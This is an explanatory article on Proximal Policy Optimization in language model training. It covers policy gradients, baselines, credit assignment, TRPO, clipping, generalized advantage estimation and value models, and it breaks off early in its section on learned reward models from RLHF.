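# Proximal Policy Optimization in Language Model Training

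## How a language model learns from its own scored responses

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it improves a system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the system. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its large-scale use on language models began in 2022 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model for following instructions, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. PPO trains a language model on text that the model has just written. The model answers a batch of prompts, and a scoring procedure rates each answer. The training then raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of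 those that turned out worse.

Generating fresh answers takes computing time, working out which tokens to credit may require a second large network, and the scores themselves can be wrong. Much of the research since 2022 concerns whether the benefits of the procedure justify these drawbacks, and several popular methods drop one part of it to save money.

### Imitating text and scoring text

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then usually train it on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes

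$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of example responses and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a token. Each term pushes up a token that somebody else has already chosen.

Developers often have no such text, only an evaluation of a finished response. Yang and colleagues list the usual kinds of evaluation: a correctness score for a final answer, a human preference between responses, and a pass or fail from a set of software tests. None of these identifies the right next token, but reinforcement learning can still use them because it needs only a number for each response the model writes.

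Learning from its own text also exposes a model to its own mistakes. Suppose a model tends to drop a minus sign, an error that never appears in the example solutions. Fine-tuning on those solutions makes the error slightly less likely, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, but no term in the formula targets it specifically. In reinforcement learning, the model makes the error itself, the response scores badly, and the update directly lowers the error's probability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists this negative feedback, and the fact that feedback applies to whole responses, among the main differences from instruction tuning. He adds that the method needs a strong starting point. If a policy never writes a good response, there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason supervised fine-tuning usually comes first.

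### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to the next state. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. An episode is one complete response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward $r_t$ is usually zero at every token except the last, where it is the score $R$ for the whole response.

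In text generation, the next state is always the old prefix plus the new token, whereas a robot's action can lead to different states because its foot may slip. All the randomness in text generation lies in the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. Researchers can therefore go back to any prefix, sample many new endings from it and count how many succeed. One small problem, described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), is that feeding a prefix back into a model does not restore the exact internal state in which the model first wrote it, which can add noise to these measurements.

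The episodes can be very long. According to Zhang's survey, a typical response is around 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, so one score has to guide about 23,000 decisions.

Four quantities describe how well things stand along the way. The return is the total reward from position $t$ onward:

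$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but language model training commonly sets it to 1. With a single reward at the end, the return is then $R$ at every position. The value of a prefix is the return that the current policy will collect from there on average, and the action value $Q$ is the same average once the next token is fixed:

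$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\mid s_t],\qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The advantage is the difference between them, $A^\pi=Q^\pi-V^\pi$. Since the next prefix follows with certainty from the token, it takes a simple form (with $\gamma=1$):

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t).$$

If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a prefix is the chance that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. A token that takes this chance from 60% to 20% has an advantage of −0.4. The average advantage over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is always zero, so a token with a positive advantage is better than the policy's average choice at that point. The values and advantages change as the policy improves.

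The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of another model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and is zero only when the two are identical.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average score of the responses that the policy writes. For one prompt that average is

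$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

To increase it, the training needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. A standard identity gets around this. Because $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

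The right-hand side is an average over responses from the policy itself, and a handful of samples can estimate it. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This gradient resembles the one used in supervised fine-tuning, except that the model's own text replaces the example text and the score weights every token. The formula doesn't require the derivative of $R$, so the score can come from a test suite or a human rater.

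Williams (1992) published this rule as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward. He also gave an episodic version, in which a network acts for several time steps and receives one reward at the end. The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the rule to language models almost unchanged, with a whole response as the episode.

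An individual update can still be very noisy. Williams therefore allowed for a baseline $b$, a number that the update subtracts from the reward, so that the weight becomes $R-b$. This leaves the expected direction alone. At a given prefix, the baseline contributes on average

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

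because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are.

Subtracting a baseline from the scores can make gradient estimates less noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and one parameter shifts probability from B to A, so that the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 11 and B scores 10, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of 5.5 and a sample of B gives −5. The average, 0.25, correctly favours A, but each single estimate is far from it, and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5 subtracted from each score, a sample of A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a sample of B gives −0.5 × −0.5. Both equal 0.25, so the estimate no longer depends on which answer is sampled. In real problems the baseline works the same way, but some noise remains.

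Williams had no theory for choosing among baselines and could report only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average helped. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) showed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the baseline may depend on anything that came before the action, so it can differ from one prefix to the next. They also noted that weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest noise possible, which makes the value of the prefix a natural baseline. The true value is unknown, so it has to be estimated.

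### The credit problem

A model might be given a problem about how many pencils there are in three boxes of 12 plus 5 loose ones. It correctly writes "3 × 12 = 36", then incorrectly writes "36 + 5 = 42" and stops. The response scores zero. If the policy solves this problem 60% of the time and the baseline is 0.6, every token in the response gets a weight of −0.6. The update makes both the correct multiplication and the faulty addition less likely.

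Suppose instead that we knew the true values, and that the chance of success was 0.6 at the start, 0.9 after the correct multiplication and 0 after the wrong sum. The first line would then have an advantage of +0.3 and the second an advantage of −0.9. These add up to the same −0.6, but now only the wrong sum is penalized. In reinforcement learning, the difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, a name that Schulman and colleagues (2015) trace to Marvin Minsky (1961).

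Sharing one score among all tokens is correct on average. In this example, nine out of ten responses that begin with the right multiplication succeed, and each gives that step a weight of +0.4. The tenth fails and gives it −0.6. The average is +0.3, which is the advantage of that step. So given enough samples, plain REINFORCE separates the good steps from the bad. Longer responses require more samples, because the effect of each action is harder to separate from the effects of all the others. Zhang calls the shared score a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. He considers it least informative for agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at the third turn, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

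Training can also reinforce errors. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model-written query that is correct except that it selects the wrong column. The training combined several rewards, and those for the query's correct parts outweighed the penalty for the wrong column. Because all tokens shared one advantage, the update reinforced the whole query, including the mistake.

PPO works token by token, but the token may not be the right unit for assigning credit. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that single tokens are too fine a unit when the only reward comes at the end, and assigns credit to whole reasoning steps instead. In the pencil example, a step is the more natural thing to praise or blame.

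### The PPO loop and its four models

PPO for language models usually involves four networks. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The reward model scores finished responses. Developers train it beforehand, typically on human comparisons between responses, and keep it fixed during PPO. Where a program can check the answer, it can replace the reward model. The value model takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward the policy will go on to receive. It is usually another large language model, and it is trained alongside the policy because the expected reward changes as the policy changes.

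One round of the loop goes as follows.

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores the responses. A KL penalty lowers the reward where the policy's token probabilities have moved away from the reference model's.
3. The value model makes a prediction at every prefix, and the software combines these predictions with the rewards to estimate an advantage for each token.
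4. A few gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of tokens with negative ones, while a rule called clipping removes the incentive to change any probability too far. The value model learns in the same phase, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and a target computed from the rewards.
5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the round starts again.

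The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. After an update, the old responses come from a slightly different policy, so strictly speaking, each batch is valid for only one gradient step. Clipping lets PPO take several steps per batch, and Lambert gives one to four as common practice.

The third step relies on the value model, whose contribution Lambert illustrates with an example. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a six-token response ends with a reward of 0.73. The value model's successive predictions are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Subtracting each prediction from the final reward gives advantages of 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Here the predictions serve only as a baseline, so even a poor value model leaves the expected update unchanged. But the first token's advantage of 0.28 also includes the effects of later tokens.

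Another option is to subtract each prediction from the next one, which gives 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, with 0 for the last token. If the predictions are right, these differences isolate what each token added, but any prediction error goes directly into the update. Schulman and colleagues considered this bias more serious than noise, because noise averages out with more samples, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples it gets. Their generalized advantage estimation, which PPO implementations commonly use, blends the two calculations.

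## 2015–2017: limiting each update and estimating credit for each token

The policy gradient gives a direction in which to change the policy, but not how far to change it. Too large a step does more damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the training text stays the same whatever happens to the model. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, so if one bad update makes it ramble or stop early, the whole next batch will have that fault. Nearly all of those responses may score zero, which leaves little signal for training. Very small steps avoid this, but they waste samples that took a lot of compute to generate.

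PPO combines a limit on the size of each update with a better way to estimate the credit each action deserves. John Schulman and his co-authors developed both between 2015 and 2017, first at the University of California, Berkeley and then at OpenAI.

### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, looked for a step size that would be certain to improve the policy. They began with an exact identity. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that wrote the current batch and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for a candidate to replace it. Then

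$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The gain equals the old policy's advantages, added up over the actions that the new policy takes. Calculating it would require fresh samples from every candidate. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) therefore uses a surrogate objective, an approximation that works with the old samples. It keeps the prefixes that the old policy wrote and adjusts only for the changed probability of the next token:

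$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\big],\qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is an estimated advantage and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 20%, the new policy would choose it twice as often at that prefix, so its advantage is multiplied by two.

For very small changes, the surrogate and the true return rise at the same rate. The approximation gets worse as the two policies move apart, because a different token leads to prefixes that the old policy seldom reached. The surrogate accounts for the first action on which the policies disagree but not for later disagreements, so its error grows with the square of the chance that they disagree. From this Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound:

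$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;\tilde L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde L$ is the return that the approximation predicts for the new policy and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. At the old policy, the right-hand side equals the true return. Any new policy that raises it is therefore certain to be better.

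The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $A_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is 39,600. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 lowers the right-hand side by 396, while the surrogate can predict a gain of at most 100. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still takes this kind of bound as its starting point for methods that train language models. But language model training commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1, which makes $C$ infinite, so the 2015 form of the bound guarantees nothing. It is better read as a reason to keep updates small.

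Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta.$$

The policies within this limit form the trust region, where the surrogate should still be reliable. To find the update, the algorithm uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. It solves this simpler problem with conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, and then searches along the resulting direction for an acceptable step length.

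With $\delta=0.01$ throughout, TRPO learned to control a simulated swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. An older method, the natural policy gradient, uses nearly the same direction but a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit. It did well on the swimmer and on a simple pole-balancing task, but it never learned to hop or walk forward. The averages cover only five runs per method, but the failures on the two harder robots suggest that how the step size was chosen mattered.

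### Replacing the constraint with clipping

TRPO was complicated to implement. It also didn't work with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value function. In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. A fixed KL penalty was not enough, because no single coefficient suited all problems, or even all stages of one problem. They proposed instead to clip the probability ratio:

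$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\bar\rho_t\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \bar\rho_t=\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon).$$

The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and replaces it with the nearest endpoint outside. The objective then takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and a ratio outside it can combine with the sign of the advantage in four ways:

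| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

Suppose the old policy chose a token with probability 20%. If the token was good and its probability has since risen to 26%, the objective is flat, so this sample no longer raises the probability. The objective is also flat if the token was bad and its probability has fallen to 14%. In both cases, the probability has already changed by more than 20% of its old value in the direction indicated by the advantage.

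The remaining two rows describe probability changes in the wrong direction. All tokens share the same network, so an update meant for other tokens can lower the probability of a good one. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero in such cases, so later steps can correct the error. With the clipped product alone, the gradient would be zero and the sample could no longer contribute to the correction.

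Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that PPO's clipped objective for each sample equals $\min(\rho A,\;A+\epsilon|A|)$. Each sample can therefore contribute at most its advantage plus $\epsilon$ times the advantage's absolute value. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the cap is 1.2 for a token with advantage 1 and −0.8 for a token with advantage −1.

### Several gradient steps from one batch

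Strictly, the plain policy gradient allows only one step per batch. Schulman and colleagues tried taking several anyway and often got destructively large updates.

PPO can reuse a batch for several updates because the ratio reweights each sampled token to reflect its current probability, and clipping drops a token from the gradient once that probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. At the start of a batch, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped, so the first step is the ordinary policy gradient. In later steps, more tokens reach the edge of the range, and the update depends on the rest. In the main robot experiments of 2017, each batch held 2,048 time steps, and the software went through it ten times in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps. For language models, NVIDIA's guide to an open training library, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, sets four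 updates per batch.

The reuse is only approximate. The ratio corrects for the changed probability of the next token, but the prefixes still come from the old policy, and the advantages still assume that the old policy generates the remaining tokens. Both errors grow as the new policy moves away from the old one. Research in 2025 and 2026 questioned whether the ratio of a single token's probabilities is a good measure of how far the policy has moved.

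### Clipping does not enforce a limit

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the range, but the ratio can still move there. Liu points out that, for a good token, the objective has the same value at every ratio above $1+\epsilon$. One large gradient step can take a ratio well past the limit, and updates for other tokens can move it further after its own gradient has become zero. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) showed that PPO neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a trust region, and proposed changes to the clipping function to address both problems.

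In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured PPO's updates while training a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit, but the average KL divergence stayed small. They concluded that the size of PPO's updates depends heavily on how the optimizer takes its steps, and suspected that this explains the method's sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate. Some implementations therefore add a separate safeguard. For example, the code accompanying OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* stops updating the policy on a batch once the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold.

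Noise in the advantages also helps keep ratios in range. Liu considers a token whose estimated advantage varies between samples, for example +2 half the time and −1 the other half, so that the token is good on average. Inside the range, the positive samples outweigh the negative ones and the ratio rises. Above 1.2, the positive samples have no gradient, while the negative ones still push the ratio down. The best ratio is therefore 1.2. If the estimate were always positive, nothing would push the ratio back down after it passed 1.2.

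In the plain policy gradient, subtracting a constant from all advantages at a prefix leaves the expected update unchanged. Liu also shows that under clipping with a KL penalty, such a shift generally changes which policy is best. The choice of baseline can then affect which policy training reaches, as well as how noisy training is.

### How much clipping contributed

The 2017 paper compared clipping with its alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues ran each setting three times per task, for a million time steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged each setting's scores over its 21 runs.

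Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ scored 0.82, against 0.76 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 0.70 for $\epsilon=0.3$. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because the trained policy scored far below the random policy on one task. The best fixed KL penalty scored 0.72, and an adaptive penalty scored 0.74. The adaptive penalty's coefficient doubled after an update that moved the policy too far and halved after one that moved it too little. These penalties measure the distance from the policy that generated the current batch, whereas language model training later added a penalty measured against a frozen reference model.

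The comparison shows that some limit was essential at these settings, but it is weaker evidence about which limit is best. A lead of 0.08 is modest with three runs per task, and a poor choice of $\epsilon$ reversed it.

PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the robot tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training, a measure that favors fast learning, in 30 games. ACER, a more complicated method that reuses older samples, had the best in 18. ACER had the best score at the end of training in 28 games, and PPO in 19.

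Engstrom and colleagues later questioned whether clipping explained the lead over TRPO. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the paper had barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of method and task, with and without these additions:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
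|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three tasks, the additions could change the score by more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. With the additions, TRPO clearly beat PPO on the humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues also report that PPO without clipping often matches the standard version. This holds for the humanoid and roughly for the hopper, but the unclipped version scored clearly lower on Walker2d.

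This result looks hard to reconcile with the 2017 score of −0.39. Learning rates probably account for part of the difference, because small steps can partly substitute for clipping. The 2017 comparison used the same learning rate for every variant, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned it, and their best runs without clipping used rates roughly four to eight times lower than standard PPO's.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), by contrast, recommends PPO's objective. This large study compared it with the plain policy gradient and several newer objectives, while also varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and each objective's own settings. PPO performed best on four of five tasks and close to the best on the fifth. Together, the results suggest that clipping is a good default but explains only part of PPO's early success. They all come from simulated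 robots controlled by small networks, so they don't show how much clipping matters for a language model.

### Building an advantage from prediction errors

Clipping controls what the training does with an advantage once it has one. The advantage itself usually comes from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the one-step prediction error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

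where $V$ is the value model's prediction.

Take a response of four tokens. Before each of them in turn, the value model predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The final reward is 0, and there is no discounting. The one-step errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_1&=0.6-0.5=0.1, & \delta_2&=0.2-0.6=-0.4,\\
\delta_3&=0.3-0.2=0.1, & \delta_4&=0-0.3=-0.3.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line compares the prediction with the actual reward, since no text remains after the fourth token.

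Instead of using each error alone as the advantage, one can wait $k$ steps before consulting the value model again:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\delta_t+\gamma\delta_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}=-V(s_t)+r_t+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k}).$$

The predictions in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. For the first token of the example, this gives 0.1 after one step, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 after two, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 after three, and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 once the response is over.

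GAE takes a weighted average of all these estimates, in which each further step counts $\lambda$ times as much as the one before:

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)}.$$

The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ steps ahead. Its total weight is $\gamma^l(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l+\lambda^{l+1}+\dots)$, which equals $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. The average therefore reduces to

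$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

In code, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the response with the rule $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$, as in NVIDIA's library. At $\lambda=0.95$, the fourth token of the example gets −0.3, the third 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = −0.185, and so on back to the first:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
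| Predicted value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.19 | −0.30 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

### Why a good token can get a negative advantage

At $\lambda=1$, every later error counts in full and all the intermediate predictions cancel. With a single reward $R$ at the end and no discounting, what remains is

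$$\hat A_t=R-V(s_t).$$

Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted just before that token. In the example, the reward is 0, so each advantage is the negative of the predicted value.

This gives the first token an advantage of −0.5, even though the prediction rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after it. If the predictions are right, the token improved the chance of success by 10 percentage points, yet the update makes that token less likely. This happens because the response failed later, and at $\lambda=1$ that failure counts toward the first token's advantage.

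As with the correct multiplication in the pencil problem, the error averages out over many samples. Of all responses that begin with this token, 60% succeed and give it +0.5, while 40% fail and give it −0.5. The average is +0.1, which is the token's true advantage.

However, averaging takes a lot of data. About 100 responses that pass through the first token would only reduce the typical error of the average to 0.05, half the size of the effect. In practice, a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so most of the averaging happens across similar prefixes as the shared network learns from them.

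"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested a more direct way to reduce this noise. Its "vine" variant returned the simulator to chosen states and tried several actions from each. This gave much more accurate advantage estimates, but it needed far more simulation and a system that allows such resets. Text generation allows them, although every extra continuation takes computing time.

### Trading bias against variance

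At $\lambda=0$, a single response is enough to give the first token an advantage estimate of +0.1, but this estimate is correct only if the value model is. Suppose the value model predicted a 0.6 chance of success after the first token when the true chance was 0.4. The token lowered the chance of success, with a true advantage of −0.1, but every response that begins with that prefix still gives it +0.1.

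Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 limit the effect of such mistakes. Written out for the first token of the example, the estimate is

$$\hat A_1=-V_1+(1-\lambda)V_2+\lambda(1-\lambda)V_3+\lambda^2(1-\lambda)V_4+\lambda^3R,$$

where $V_1$ to $V_4$ are the four predictions. At $\lambda=0.95$, the prediction after the first token has a weight of only 0.05, so an error of 0.2 in it changes the estimate by 0.01. The actual reward has a weight of 0.86. That is why the advantages at $\lambda=0.95$ are so close to those at $\lambda=1$, and why the good first token still gets a strongly negative one. The weight of the reward shrinks with every additional token, which became a problem once responses grew to thousands of tokens.

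The first term, $-V_1$, is a baseline and adds no bias. Only the predictions made after the token can add bias, and they cancel at $\lambda=1$. Lowering $\gamma$ also reduces noise, but it adds bias even when the value model is perfect, because it discounts the delayed effects of an action.

In 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99. On a pole-balancing task, averaged over 21 runs, learning was fastest between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. They found that $\lambda=0$ caused excessive bias and poor performance. When the robot learned to stand up from the floor, though, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well, so going below 1 did not always help.

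The PPO paper used $\lambda=0.95$, and NVIDIA's guide gives the same value for language models, with $\gamma=1$. But the walking robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for moving forward, while a language model typically gets one score at the end. The value model then has a much larger role in connecting early actions to the result, and the robot experiments provide little evidence about whether the same $\lambda$ suits that task.

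### Training the value model

The value model's squared-error loss is

$$L^{V}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The simplest target is the return that actually followed. In the example this is 0 at all four positions, so the loss pulls every prediction down. Other responses with similar prefixes succeed and pull the predictions up towards 1. The average minimizes a squared error, so with scores of 0 and 1 the best prediction is the chance of success.

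Another target for the value model is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. At $\lambda=1$ this equals the actual return. At $\lambda=0$ the targets in the example are 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. The first three are the value model's later predictions, and only the last comes from the reward. Schulman and colleagues tried targets of this kind in 2015 and noticed no difference in performance compared with using the actual return.

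The order in which the advantages are computed and the models are updated also matters. If the value model fitted the current batch perfectly before the advantages were computed, all the one-step errors would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Schulman and colleagues therefore used the value model's predictions from before its update. NVIDIA's library updates the value model before the policy, but it avoids the problem by computing the advantages before either update.

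Where the policy and value model share a network, PPO trains both at once by maximizing

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}-c_1L^{V}+c_2S.$$

Here $S$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. The Atari experiments used $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$. The robot experiments compared above used separate networks for the policy and the value function, with no entropy bonus. NVIDIA's library gives the value model the same architecture as the policy but trains it separately.

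Many implementations also limit how far the value predictions can move, with a rule that Engstrom and colleagues found in the standard code:

$$L^V=\max\Big[(V_\phi-V^{\text{target}})^2,\;\big(\operatorname{clip}(V_\phi,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)-V^{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big].$$

If the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the loss stops falling once the prediction reaches 0.3. Engstrom and colleagues tested this rule, called value clipping, alongside three of the other additions. They found that reward scaling, the network's initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect on the results, but they did not list value clipping among the additions that mattered. Value clipping is off by default in NVIDIA's library but on in the library's reference recipe.

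## 2019–2022: a learned reward model guides the training

Programmers wrote the formulas that rewarded the simulated robots of 2015–2017, for example for moving forward. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic trained reward models to predict these preferences, then used PPO to train language models to score well on them. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), brought PPO into wide use on language models. It also added a source of error, because the reward model's predictions could be wrong.

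### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Human labelers saw four outputs for the same prompt and picked the best. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed.

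Later projects trained their reward models on pairs. The reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, $R_\psi(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$. If $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training minimizes

$$L^{\text{RM}}(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_w)-R_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

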